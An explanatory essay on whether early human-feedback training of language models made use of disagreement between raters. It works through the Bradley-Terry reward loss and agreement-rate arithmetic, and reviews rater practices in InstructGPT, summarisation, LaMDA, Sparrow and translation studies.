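# Did Human-Feedback Training Use Disagreement Between Raters Before AI Feedback Arrived?

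## How preference labels train a model, and three ways disagreement can survive in them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's opinions of its answers. A developer shows a person a prompt with two answers and asks which is better. After collecting tens of thousands of these choices, the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of answer people picked. Since December 2022, developers have increasingly had another language model choose instead, a practice known as AI feedback.

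A common complaint about AI feedback is that when a single model issues all the labels, training loses the information that disagreement between people gives about what they want. This complaint holds only if the older human pipelines carried that disagreement into training. Checking whether they did takes some groundwork, partly because "using disagreement" can mean at least three different things.

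### From comparisons to a chat model

Before preference labels were used to train chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used them to train simulated robots and Atari players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed better behavior. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the robot or game player then learned by trial and error to get high scores from the network. This saved labor because people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the network scored the rest.

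Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people who label comparisons. The raters first wrote good answers themselves, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The raters then ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt. Each ranking was split into comparisons, each made up of one prompt and two candidate answers, so one rater's ranking of four answers gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, they tuned the chat model. It wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chat model toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving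 too far from its starting point.

People don't rate answers in that last step, so disagreement between raters can affect the tuning only through the reward model's scores.

AI feedback changed little of this. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human raters for 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness but replaced them with an AI labeler for 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. The labeler was a language model that received the conversation, two answers and a written principle, and picked the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice format. The steps after labeling stayed the same. Bai and colleagues also point out that RLHF had already gone some way in this direction, since the score that tunes the chat model comes from a network rather than a person.

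Human and AI feedback can be compared fairly directly because only the source of the labels changed. The question is what information human raters supplied that the rest of the pipeline could use.

### The formula that turns choices into scores

Reward models get from choices to scores with a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

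P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches one as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every score leaves the chances unchanged.

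Training means choosing scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is near zero when the reward model scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, and large when it does the reverse.

Now suppose raters differ. Say 80% of a rater population prefers A to B; that share is the preference rate, p = 0.8. If many raters from this population label the pair, then 80% of the labels pull A's score up and 20% pull it down, and the average loss at a gap of d = r(A) − r(B) is −0.8 ln P − 0.2 ln(1 − P), with P the logistic function of d. With no gap the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 3, which amounts to predicting that 95% of raters choose A, it is 0.65. The minimum, 0.50, lies where P equals the actual rate of 0.8. There e^d = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so

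d = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

In general, the best gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of the preference. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the gap in the earlier summarization work they built on as the log odds.

So a Bradley-Terry reward model does respond to disagreement, by learning a small reward gap for pairs that split the raters and a large one for pairs on which most raters agreed. If every rater chose A, widening the gap would always lower the loss, so only the limits of the model and the training run would stop the gap from growing. Oddly, this means a noisy rater can be more informative than a perfectly consistent one, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. How often the noisy rater picks the worse answer shows how close the two answers are, whereas the consistent rater's choices show only which is better.

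A preference label can be hard or soft. A hard label is a choice, A or B, and a soft label is a probability, such as 0.7 for A. The same loss has accepted both from the start. Christiano and colleagues stored each judgment as a distribution over the two clips, with all the weight on one clip for a clear choice and half on each for a tie. Eight hard labels for A and two for B produce exactly the same total loss as ten soft labels of 0.8 for A. An AI labeler can output soft labels directly, as the probabilities it assigns to the options, but a 0.8 from a model is that model's confidence and need not match the share of any group of people who would choose A. Human raters could in principle give graded judgments too, by saying how much better one answer is. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that in practice almost everyone reduces such judgments to chosen and rejected before training.

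### Three things "using disagreement" can mean

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem. Answer A is encouraging, answer B lists the faults, and 80% of the rater population prefers A. A dataset could preserve information about the other 20% in three ways.

The most obvious way disagreement can survive is as a **vote split**. If five raters judge this comparison, the developer can record the result, perhaps four to one. The developer has to pay for several raters per comparison, because one rater's "A" doesn't show whether the next would have chosen "B". The split then shows which specific comparisons people disagree on.

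The developer also has to keep the votes separate afterwards, because replacing them with the majority answer makes the reward model's scores overstate how much the raters agreed. With p = 0.8, a majority of three raters picks A 89.6% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 94.2% of the time. A reward model trained on those majority labels settles at a gap of 2.15 or 2.79, while the raters' actual split corresponds to a gap of 1.39.

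Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a general version of this for a simple classifier. Training on every individual label recovers the right probabilities, while training on majority labels inflates the classifier's confidence roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of labelers. Their experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one gave the same result. They also find that majority voting holds up better when the assumed model of the labelers is wrong. Their theory assumes that all labelers apply the same underlying rule with some noise, so it does not directly cover people who want different things.

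The **preference rate** is easier to overlook because it can preserve disagreement even with one rater per comparison. Suppose a hundred users each submit a different poem. Each poem gets an encouraging answer and a fault-finding one, and a different rater compares each pair. If about 80 raters pick the encouraging answer and 20 pick the other, the disagreement is visible only across the dataset, because each comparison has a single label. A reward model that treats the hundred pairs as alike will still end up near the 1.39 gap.

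This works on the assumption that each label is a random draw from the population, coming up A with probability p, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They remark that mainstream reward models depend on it, mostly without anyone noticing.

It can fail in a few ways. The raters may not resemble the population of interest. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The reward model may also memorize individual labels instead of pooling similar ones, and then score the encouraging answer much higher for some poems and much lower for others, depending on who labeled them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each ranking as one unit.

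Raters can also be careless. Liu and colleagues model a rater who sometimes answers at random. A population that unanimously preferred A but answered at random 40% of the time would produce the same 80/20 labels as an attentive population in which 20% preferred B. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that 10% of answers were random. Lambert lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the open questions about preference data, and a pooled rate alone cannot answer it.

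The preference rate doesn't record **who disagreed**. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model. Their main example is the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If, say, 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, the reward model learns to score Pell Grant information low, and the students who need it stop seeing it.

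Compare that with a user base in which every student is lukewarm about the Pell Grant and picks the other content four times out of five. The preference rate is 0.8 in both cases, and so is the gap of 1.39. In one case a fifth of the users have a strong and consistent need that the chatbot no longer meets, and in the other nobody minds much. Labels combined anonymously cannot separate the two. (Over many answers, as the three authors prove, a reward model trained this way ranks them by Borda count, the average rate at which each one beats the others.)

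To use rater identity, a developer must record it and let it affect training, for instance by fitting separate reward models to separate people or groups. If the developer records rater IDs but the reward model never receives them, rater identity is still hidden context. Kaufmann and colleagues report that methods for handling raters who differ either learn each rater's preferences separately or learn the group's average, and that the second is more common.

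These distinctions matter for the complaint about AI feedback because a pipeline can keep one of the three and lose the others. A dataset with a single anonymous label per comparison has no vote splits or rater identities, but it may still hold a good preference rate. The claim that human pipelines used disagreement could therefore be true in one sense and false in the other two.

### Getting from an agreement rate to a preference rate

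Papers often report disagreement as an agreement rate, meaning how often two raters give the same label to the same comparison. It converts to a preference rate quite simply. Draw two raters independently from a population in which a share p prefers A. Both choose A with probability p², and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the expected agreement of two independent raters, which multiplies their shares for each category and adds the products. With two options and a population split 80/20, the formula gives 0.64 + 0.04, or 68% agreement.

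People tend to read 68% as if the scale started at zero. It starts at 50%, because two coin-flippers agree half the time, and a four-to-one majority only gets you to 68%. Run backwards, the formula is p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2 for an agreement rate a. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which converts to a split of about 84 to 16. A separate group of raters, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, or about 87 to 13. (The conversion only works for choices between two answers. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early language-model study whose researchers agreed about 60% of the time when picking among four options. Chance there is 25%, so the figure means something quite different.)

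The 80/20 figure assumes that every comparison has the same split, and real comparisons surely don't. Suppose raters are unanimous on 36% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 64%. The agreement rate is again 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, but no comparison has an 80/20 split.

An agreement rate sets limits on the average size of the majority. The average is largest when every comparison splits in the same proportion, and smallest when some are unanimous and the rest split evenly. At 68% agreement, the average majority is therefore between 68% and 80%. For InstructGPT's training raters the range is about 73% to 84%, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine where in that range they fell or which prompts they disagreed on.

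## What the founding papers record: mostly one label per comparison

Most of the teams that established RLHF published an agreement rate between raters, which they could calculate only because two or more people had labeled some of the same comparisons. They collected few of these repeated labels, though, and used them mainly to check on their raters. The reward models learned mostly from comparisons with one label each.

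### Game clips and text continuations

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose which video clips to show people by looking for disagreement between neural networks, not between raters. They trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels they had so far. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would pick, and sent their contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Networks trained on slightly different data tend to diverge where the data are thin, so a new label there should improve them more. Christiano and colleagues call the method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

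Each pair of clips shown to a person got one recorded judgment. Several contractors sometimes worked on the same training run, and Christiano and colleagues don't report how often two of them would have agreed. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as simulated labels computed from the game's real score, or slightly worse, and often they matched only a simulated set 40% smaller. The researchers suggest that this may be because contractors made mistakes, labeled the same run differently from one another, or worked at uneven speeds, and they hoped that better outsourcing would help.

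Treating inconsistency as a fault was reasonable here because the tasks had right answers. For a simulated robot called Hopper, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved to the right, and to consider height only if the two clips were roughly tied. A contractor who picked the robot moving left had probably misread the instructions. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes. For any task, contractors could click "tie" or "can't tell", and the researchers dropped every pair marked "can't tell".

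Cost was also a reason not to collect more than one label per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a training run cost about $25. Having five contractors label each pair of clips would have raised the labor cost to roughly $180.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Raters from the data-labeling company Scale AI read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or the most vivid one. For the summarization tasks, they read a Reddit post or a news article and picked the best of four summaries.

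Ziegler and colleagues did collect vote splits. They had five different raters answer each question in a 5% sample to estimate agreement. Because each of these questions used five labels, the sample took about a fifth of all the labels. In a run with 60,000 labels, about 2,500 questions would have had five votes each. But the training loss they give takes one chosen answer at a time and includes nothing to mark the questions on which raters disagreed.

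Agreement was low. Two of the paper's authors answered 100 of the repeated questions and gave the same answer 62% of the time on happy continuations and 61% on Reddit summaries, against 25% by chance. The paper contains two versions of the figures for Scale's raters. According to the main text, the authors agreed with these raters 38% of the time on continuations and 46% on summaries. In the appendix table, those are the rates at which the raters agreed with each other, and the authors agreed with the raters 44% and 38% of the time. The table is more likely to be right, since it lists each kind of pair separately and the numbers in the text exactly match its rater-to-rater row.

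The correction changes the result for summaries. According to the table, the raters agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the authors 38% of the time, while the authors agreed with one another 61% of the time. You would expect this pattern if each group had its own idea of a good summary, but it's only suggestive because the author figures have a five-point margin of error. The trained model's behavior also fits this explanation, since it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and when three raters compared its Reddit summaries with human-written ones, the majority preferred the model's 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had not asked raters to reward copying, but suspected that they were checking for it as a quick test of accuracy. They describe the outcome as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the raters judged.

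Scale screened freelancers by their agreement with trusted raters. It first taught the task to a few trusted raters and collected questions that several of them answered the same way. It then mixed these questions in with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This is a sensible way to catch careless people, but because the test used only questions with a consensus answer, it can't show whether a freelancer's answers to contested questions were careless or just different.

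The researchers knew that some of the disagreement wasn't carelessness. They write that raters who understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent still differed a lot, because one summary might be inaccurate while another left something out, and people weigh those faults differently. They doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would solve all the practical problems. They preferred to make the task less ambiguous, for example by having a rater describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing a winner. Two raters might disagree about which problem was worst but still agree that both were real.

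In one part of the project, the final evaluation, Ziegler and colleagues paid three raters to judge every test item. The model that most of them chose won the item, so a 2–1 vote counted the same as a 3–0 vote.

### A hands-on team for summaries

The mismatch over copying shaped OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues again trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and tried to keep raters close to their own view of quality. They define the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and explain that they hired raters because they didn't have time to do all the comparisons themselves.

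New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these, they learned right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. They could then ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours, and sometimes discuss disagreements with the researchers by video call. The researchers fired the lowest performers as the project went on.

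Most comparisons went to one rater. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they had differed. Raters recorded their choice on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. These ratings could have served as a kind of soft label, but the loss function uses only which summary the rater preferred.

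The agreement rates varied with the difficulty of the comparison. Raters matched the researchers about 65% of the time when the weakest raters had the hardest comparisons, and about 85% when the best raters had the easiest ones. The researchers matched each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. They reached about 95% only on comparisons that they had discussed with each other. (All of these figures leave out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which probably makes agreement look a little higher than it was.)

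On the subset with the most researcher labels, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, the two rates may well be the same. The researchers' disagreement is still a little awkward for a project that used their judgments as the standard.

Across the training data, two raters gave the same label 72% of the time, which implies a split of about 83 to 17 if raters divided in the same proportion on every comparison. As with InstructGPT, this rate alone doesn't show how evenly the disagreement was spread, but Stiennon and colleagues also checked labels against the researchers' choices. On comparisons with enough labels, a single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three raters matched them 77% of the time.

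The five-point gain suggests that disagreement about summaries was spread over many comparisons with a clear favorite and a steady minority, rather than concentrated in a few evenly divided ones. If raters had been unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, adding two more raters would have gained nothing, because the answer would stay the same on the first group and the majority would still be a coin flip on the second. If every comparison had split 83 to 17, and the researchers' opinions had split the same way, the majority of three would have picked the more popular answer about 92% of the time and matched a researcher about 78% of the time. The actual figure, 77%, is much closer to this second case. The estimate is rough, since it comes from only part of the data and an error of two or three points would change it a lot.

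Random rater errors also don't explain the numbers. If the researchers had always been right and each rater had independently erred 28% of the time, two raters would have agreed only about 60% of the time, not 72%.

Stiennon and colleagues conclude that combining several labels would give more reliable data, but they usually collected only one per comparison so they could cover as many comparisons as possible. They found that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Collecting three labels per comparison on the same budget would have cut the number of comparisons to a third, which on that trend would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. More reliable labels might have made up for that loss.

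They also tried filtering the labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out labels that raters were unsure about made it worse, and leaving out raters with poor agreement rates didn't help. This is some evidence that the labels of people who often disagreed with the majority held usable information. Filtering also matters because a dataset with one label per comparison can preserve the preference rate only if it keeps the minority's labels.

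The researchers limit their approach to tasks like summarization, where they say it is fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. Where people might disagree about how a model should behave, they write that researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard and that they would hire raters from the groups the technology affects.

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's crowdworkers

InstructGPT was that kind of task, since its users could ask for almost anything. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless kept much of the summary project's approach. They tested candidates on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers, and writing answers to delicate prompts. For flagging and ranking, they set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because they wanted a team that covered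 a wide range and couldn't legally hire by demographic group.

A cutoff like this can shift the preference rate before training starts. Suppose 80% of candidates prefer encouraging comments on poems and 20% prefer blunt ones, the researchers prefer encouragement, and the test removes half of the blunt group. Then 89% of the remaining raters prefer encouragement, and the reward model learns a gap of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 instead of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The real effect was probably smaller, because the test covered many kinds of prompt. The cutoff mostly affected people who disagreed with the researchers broadly, and someone who differed only about poems could still pass.

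The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired from the same companies without a screening test. These figures give no sign that screening made raters more alike, though they don't prove it was useless, because the two groups may have labeled different material.

In the limitations section of their 2022 paper on the best-known human-feedback pipeline, Ouyang and colleagues write that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor, "for cost reasons". They add that several labels per example could have shown where contractors disagree, and therefore where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them. They also question whether following the average rater is the right response to disagreement. If a text mostly affects a minority group, they suggest, the preferences of raters from that group might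 deserve more weight.

Having raters rank several answers at a time produced more comparisons but did not add raters to any of them. If a rater who ranks nine answers prefers long ones, that preference may affect all 36 resulting comparisons, and none of them show whether other raters would agree.

The researchers knew who had labeled what, because they used that information in an experiment. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the groups had similar tastes on average. But all the raters had passed the same screening, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict people who hadn't. In the final pipeline, the researchers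 didn't use the groups and trained one reward model on everyone's labels.

What the raters disagreed about is less clear. Contractors tagged many of the prompts in the reward model's training data, marking 6.9% as containing sensitive content, 7.7% as asking for opinions and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. Even if these categories never overlapped and raters split evenly on every such prompt, that would explain only about 8 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement. Most of the disagreement probably came from more ordinary prompts, where it could still reflect real differences in taste, as with the poem.

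Anthropic took a looser approach in its own RLHF work, which Bai and others published in 2022, before *Constitutional AI*. Its researchers didn't filter crowdworkers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, apart from banning a few who produced very poor data. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne (2026) quotes the main passages in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

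They reasoned that a varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset that they had checked and filtered more heavily. This still favors many comparisons over several votes on each. It should preserve the crowd's preference rate better than OpenAI's method, because nobody was dismissed for disagreeing with the staff. But one crowdworker might have read "harmless" as polite and another as legally safe, and the label alone wouldn't show which meaning a worker had used. Siththaranjan and colleagues would count that missing information as hidden context.

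### Why designers wanted agreement

Coyne thinks these differences arise because developers have had three different jobs in mind for raters, usually without saying which. Raters used for **extension** apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Raters used for **evidence** help the designers find out something, which could be a fact, such as whether an answer is accurate, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. When raters have **authority**, their answers count because of who they are. Coyne thinks this would require a random or representative sample of the public, which he compares to a "mini-legislature", and designers who had agreed to be bound by its decisions.

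The meaning of a split vote depends on the raters' job. Suppose five raters compare the two responses to the poem, and four prefer the encouraging one. If their job is to apply the company's views, the fifth has probably misjudged what the company wants, and the designers can correct or replace that person. If their job is to provide evidence about a fact, such as which response quotes the poem accurately, the fifth has probably made a mistake. In either case, designers can safely ignore the dissenter, and it makes sense to test raters by how often they agree.

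If the question is what users like, though, the four-to-one split is itself the result. Coyne says designers should then pass on the share of raters who chose each answer, not just the winner, and shouldn't test raters for agreement, because there is no reason to expect it. If the raters have the authority to decide, the split is a vote. Coyne thinks only a moral argument about fairness can settle whether the majority should simply win or the minority deserves some protection.

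He places all three OpenAI language projects under extension. The summary project fits best, because Stiennon and colleagues' explanation of why they hired raters nearly restates Coyne's definition, and they enforced it with training, feedback and firing. Ziegler and colleagues' project also fits reasonably well, since they taught the task partly through about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves, although the hidden test questions came from what Scale's trusted raters agreed on. For the robots and Atari games, extension and evidence about a fact are nearly the same, because the researchers wanted raters to report who was winning.

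InstructGPT is a harder case. Coyne quotes Ouyang and colleagues as writing that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". That phrase comes from a longer list of influences, which also includes the preferences of their raters and of the customers whose prompts they used. They also deny that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Their methods support Coyne's reading more than their stated aims do, because they tested candidate raters against their own labels and decided that raters should put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

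Coyne does notice that the picture is mixed. He says that testing candidates on their sensitivity to different groups suggests the researchers wanted evidence from them, which he thinks works against the goal of extension. He also criticizes the instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because raters can't tell from it whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. He argues that this confusion may partly explain why agreement rates are often low. The example is a bit unfair to Ouyang and colleagues, since it comes from the instructions for their final evaluation, and several paragraphs of explanation follow it. But the explanation ends with an instruction to settle borderline cases by asking which answer the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question is about the rater's own taste, so people with different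 tastes should answer it differently.

Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 work as evidence, and the passages he quotes support this. An appeal to the wisdom of the crowd only makes sense if the crowd knows something that the designers don't. It is less clear whether the researchers wanted facts or opinions, which affects how to interpret disagreement. If harm is objective, averaging over crowdworkers cancels out their mistakes, but if it depends on people's standards, the spread of answers is part of what the researchers were trying to learn. Coyne adds that Anthropic kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases with its crowdworkers, which would have brought some of the staff's views back in.

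None of these five teams treated raters as having authority. Coyne's examples of methods that do include jury learning, which models each rater separately and lets the developer choose whose opinions count and in what proportion. He also warns developers who have controlled what raters said against presenting a system as the product of independent human judgment, because this can appear to shift responsibility for the system's harms onto the raters. OpenAI picked its raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, and Anthropic picked its crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations, so people who say that AI labelers silence the public's disagreement have little reason to assume that the earlier raters represented the public.

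The table sets out what each team did.

| Pipeline | Labels per training comparison | How the team chose and checked raters | Agreement between raters | What the team did about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | One | Written rules for each task | No figure | Named it as a possible cause of weaker results |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | One, but five on a 5% sample | Hidden test questions on which trusted raters agreed | 38% and 46% on four-way choices, where chance is 25% | Estimated agreement from the repeated questions |
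| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Usually one, plus a shared pool of questions | Paid training, agreement with researchers, firing the lowest performers | 72% | Discussed cases with raters; found that dropping low-agreement raters didn't help |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Mostly one | Soft cutoff at 75% agreement with researchers, plus a writing test | 72.6%, and 77.3% in an unscreened group | Trained one reward model on everyone's labels |
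| Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work, as Coyne quotes it | Preferred more data to heavier checking | Quality and variety of conversations, with no filter for agreement | Not a basis for choosing raters | Relied on varied data and the wisdom of the crowd |

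## Pipelines that did collect several ratings per item, and what they did with them

Ouyang and colleagues couldn't tell which comparisons their raters disagreed on, because most comparisons had only one label. But at least four projects from before *Constitutional AI* came out in December 2022 asked several people to rate some of the same answers. Google and DeepMind reduced the votes to a yes or a no for two chat assistants. Machine translation researchers trained on the vote shares instead. A DeepMind team went furthest, with a reward model that predicted what each person would prefer.

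### Votes turned into a yes or a no

Google's LaMDA chat models learned from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report that five crowdworkers judged every answer in the quality data, each marking "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether it was sensible, specific and interesting. For safety, three crowdworkers checked each answer against a list of objectives that Google had drawn from its AI principles.

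The quality data covered 6,400 conversations. The paper's text gives a total of 121,000 turns and its summary table gives 61,000, which is about what you get by counting only the model's turns. Even by the smaller count, crowdworkers made about 300,000 judgments of sensibleness alone.

Training used very little of the detail in those votes. An answer counted as sensible if at least three of its five raters said yes, and the same rule applied to specific and interesting. It counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of three raters said it broke no rule. The model trained on a 1 or a 0, so a 3–2 vote gave the same label as a 5–0 vote.

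Suppose one person in five would find a certain kind of answer interesting. At least three out of five random crowdworkers will say so only about 6% of the time. A model trained on many such answers learns to predict 6% instead of the real 20%. Majority labels cause the same exaggeration in comparisons.

The order of the questions made it even harder for answers that divided crowdworkers to score well. A crowdworker who didn't find an answer sensible wasn't asked the other two questions, and the researchers recorded "no" for both. If two of five crowdworkers thought a joke made no sense, it could count as interesting only if the other three all found it specific and interesting.

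LaMDA used the votes to filter and rank candidate answers, so a yes or a no was enough. It didn't use them for reinforcement learning. One model both wrote several candidates and predicted their ratings. It dropped those that looked unsafe and ranked the rest by a weighted sum, in which the predicted chance of being sensible counted three times as much as the chance of being specific or of being interesting. Asking five people was a good way to get the dependable labels the researchers wanted.

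The safety rule is more awkward because Thoppilan and colleagues deliberately recruited a demographically diverse group of crowdworkers for it. If a remark offends one group, a rater from that group may be the only one of the three to object, and a single objection does not change the result under a two-of-three rule.

DeepMind's chat assistant Sparrow came out eight months later, and its developers once used the opposite rule. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained it with RLHF on two kinds of human judgment. In one task, raters picked the best of several answers. In the other, a rater tried to make Sparrow break one of 23 rules, such as a ban on giving financial advice, and the same rater normally judged whether it had.

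For one study, the researchers had other people rate 1,078 conversations again, with two raters for each rule. They note that this was not their usual protocol. When they trained classifiers on part of this data, they counted a rule as broken if either rater said so.

The choice between these two rules greatly affects how often a minority's objection decides the label. If 20% of people think an answer is harmful, LaMDA's two-of-three rule marks it unsafe about 10% of the time, while the either-of-two rule marks it as a violation 36% of the time. Letting one objection decide makes sense if missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm, but the label no longer shows whether one rater objected or both.

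Glaese and colleagues were mainly testing whether narrower questions make raters agree more. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.37 when raters judged whether a conversation was harmful in general, and 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers to all the specific harm rules into one verdict. This supports Ziegler and colleagues' suspicion three years earlier that some disagreement comes from vague questions. A classifier trained with the separate rules had an 85% chance of ranking a violating conversation above a compliant one, compared with 77% for a classifier trained without them. Agreement stayed low on the subtler rules, though, including the one against microaggressions.

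Preferences were harder to agree on. In the main evaluation, where raters chose among three answers, two raters picked the same one 67% of the time, excluding ties. A population that split 80%, 10% and 10% on every question would agree about that often. These were screened raters, who had to be native English speakers in the UK with a university degree. They practiced on examples with the researchers' answers, and their data counted only if they got at least 75% of the check questions right.

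Glaese and colleagues call the agreement "fairly low" and point out that earlier projects, including InstructGPT, had trained on similar labels anyway. They hoped to raise agreement in future work. They also published their raters' ages, incomes and ethnicities (81% were white), but the reward models received only the conversation, the answer and, for rule judgments, the rule, with no information about the rater.

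Sparrow's preference training recorded indecision only through ties. In some of the data, raters could mark a comparison as a tie, and the training target then gave each answer an equal probability. Christiano and colleagues had done the same with video clips. A tie records one rater's uncertainty, so it would not capture disagreement between two raters with strong opposite views.

### Shares of the vote as training targets

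Machine translation researchers asked how far they could trust human feedback before anyone used it to train a chatbot. An earlier project had tried to improve translations of product titles using 148,000 star ratings that users of an e-commerce site had given to about 70,000 titles. It failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were the cause.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reliable human feedback on translations could be. They used two systems to translate German sentences from TED talks into English and kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Fourteen students who knew both languages compared the pairs and could say they had no preference. In a separate task, 16 students scored each translation from 1 to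 5.

The same raters judged some of the translations twice, which showed how much of the disagreement between raters could come from individual raters being inconsistent. For comparisons, alpha was 0.24 between raters and averaged 0.51 between a rater's first and second answers.

Both numbers are low, and together they suggest that noise was only part of the problem. If you treat alpha as a correlation, which is loose, you can correct the agreement between raters for how unsteady each of them was. Dividing 0.24 by 0.51 gives about 0.47, so even perfectly steady raters would have agreed only partly. A second piece of evidence points the same way. When the researchers kept only the five most consistent raters, whose agreement with themselves averaged 0.73, agreement between raters rose, but only to 0.39. (Five students is a very small group to base this on.)

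Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of rating, and treated the votes differently in each.

For comparisons, they used the vote shares as training targets. If nine raters preferred one translation and five preferred the other, the target in the Bradley-Terry loss was 9/14, or 0.64, and the loss pulled the score gap toward ln(9/5) ≈ 0.59. This 2018 work therefore trained on the vote split, using the same loss that chatbot developers later used on single labels.

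Some raters score harshly and others generously, so the researchers converted each 1-to-5 score to its distance above or below that rater's own average. This raised alpha between raters from 0.23 to 0.28. They then averaged the converted scores for each translation and trained a model to predict the mean. Averaging hides disagreement, so a translation that half the raters loved and half hated gets about the same target as one that everybody thought was mediocre.

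The averaged scores worked better. Tuning a translation system with the reward model for scores raised its BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 27.0 to 28.1, while tuning with the reward model for comparisons raised it to 27.8. This isn't a fair test of whether keeping the split between raters is useful, because the two reward models also differed in the kind of question people answered, and both had very little data.

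One result hints slightly that the split between raters was useful. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained on artificial ratings computed from a reference translation. With scores, the artificial ratings gave a better reward model than the human ones. With comparisons, the two were about equal, and they suggest this is because the shares from several raters hold more information than a formula based on one reference. Keeping only the most consistent raters slightly improved the model trained on scores and slightly worsened the one trained on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues later found much the same when they tried dropping raters.

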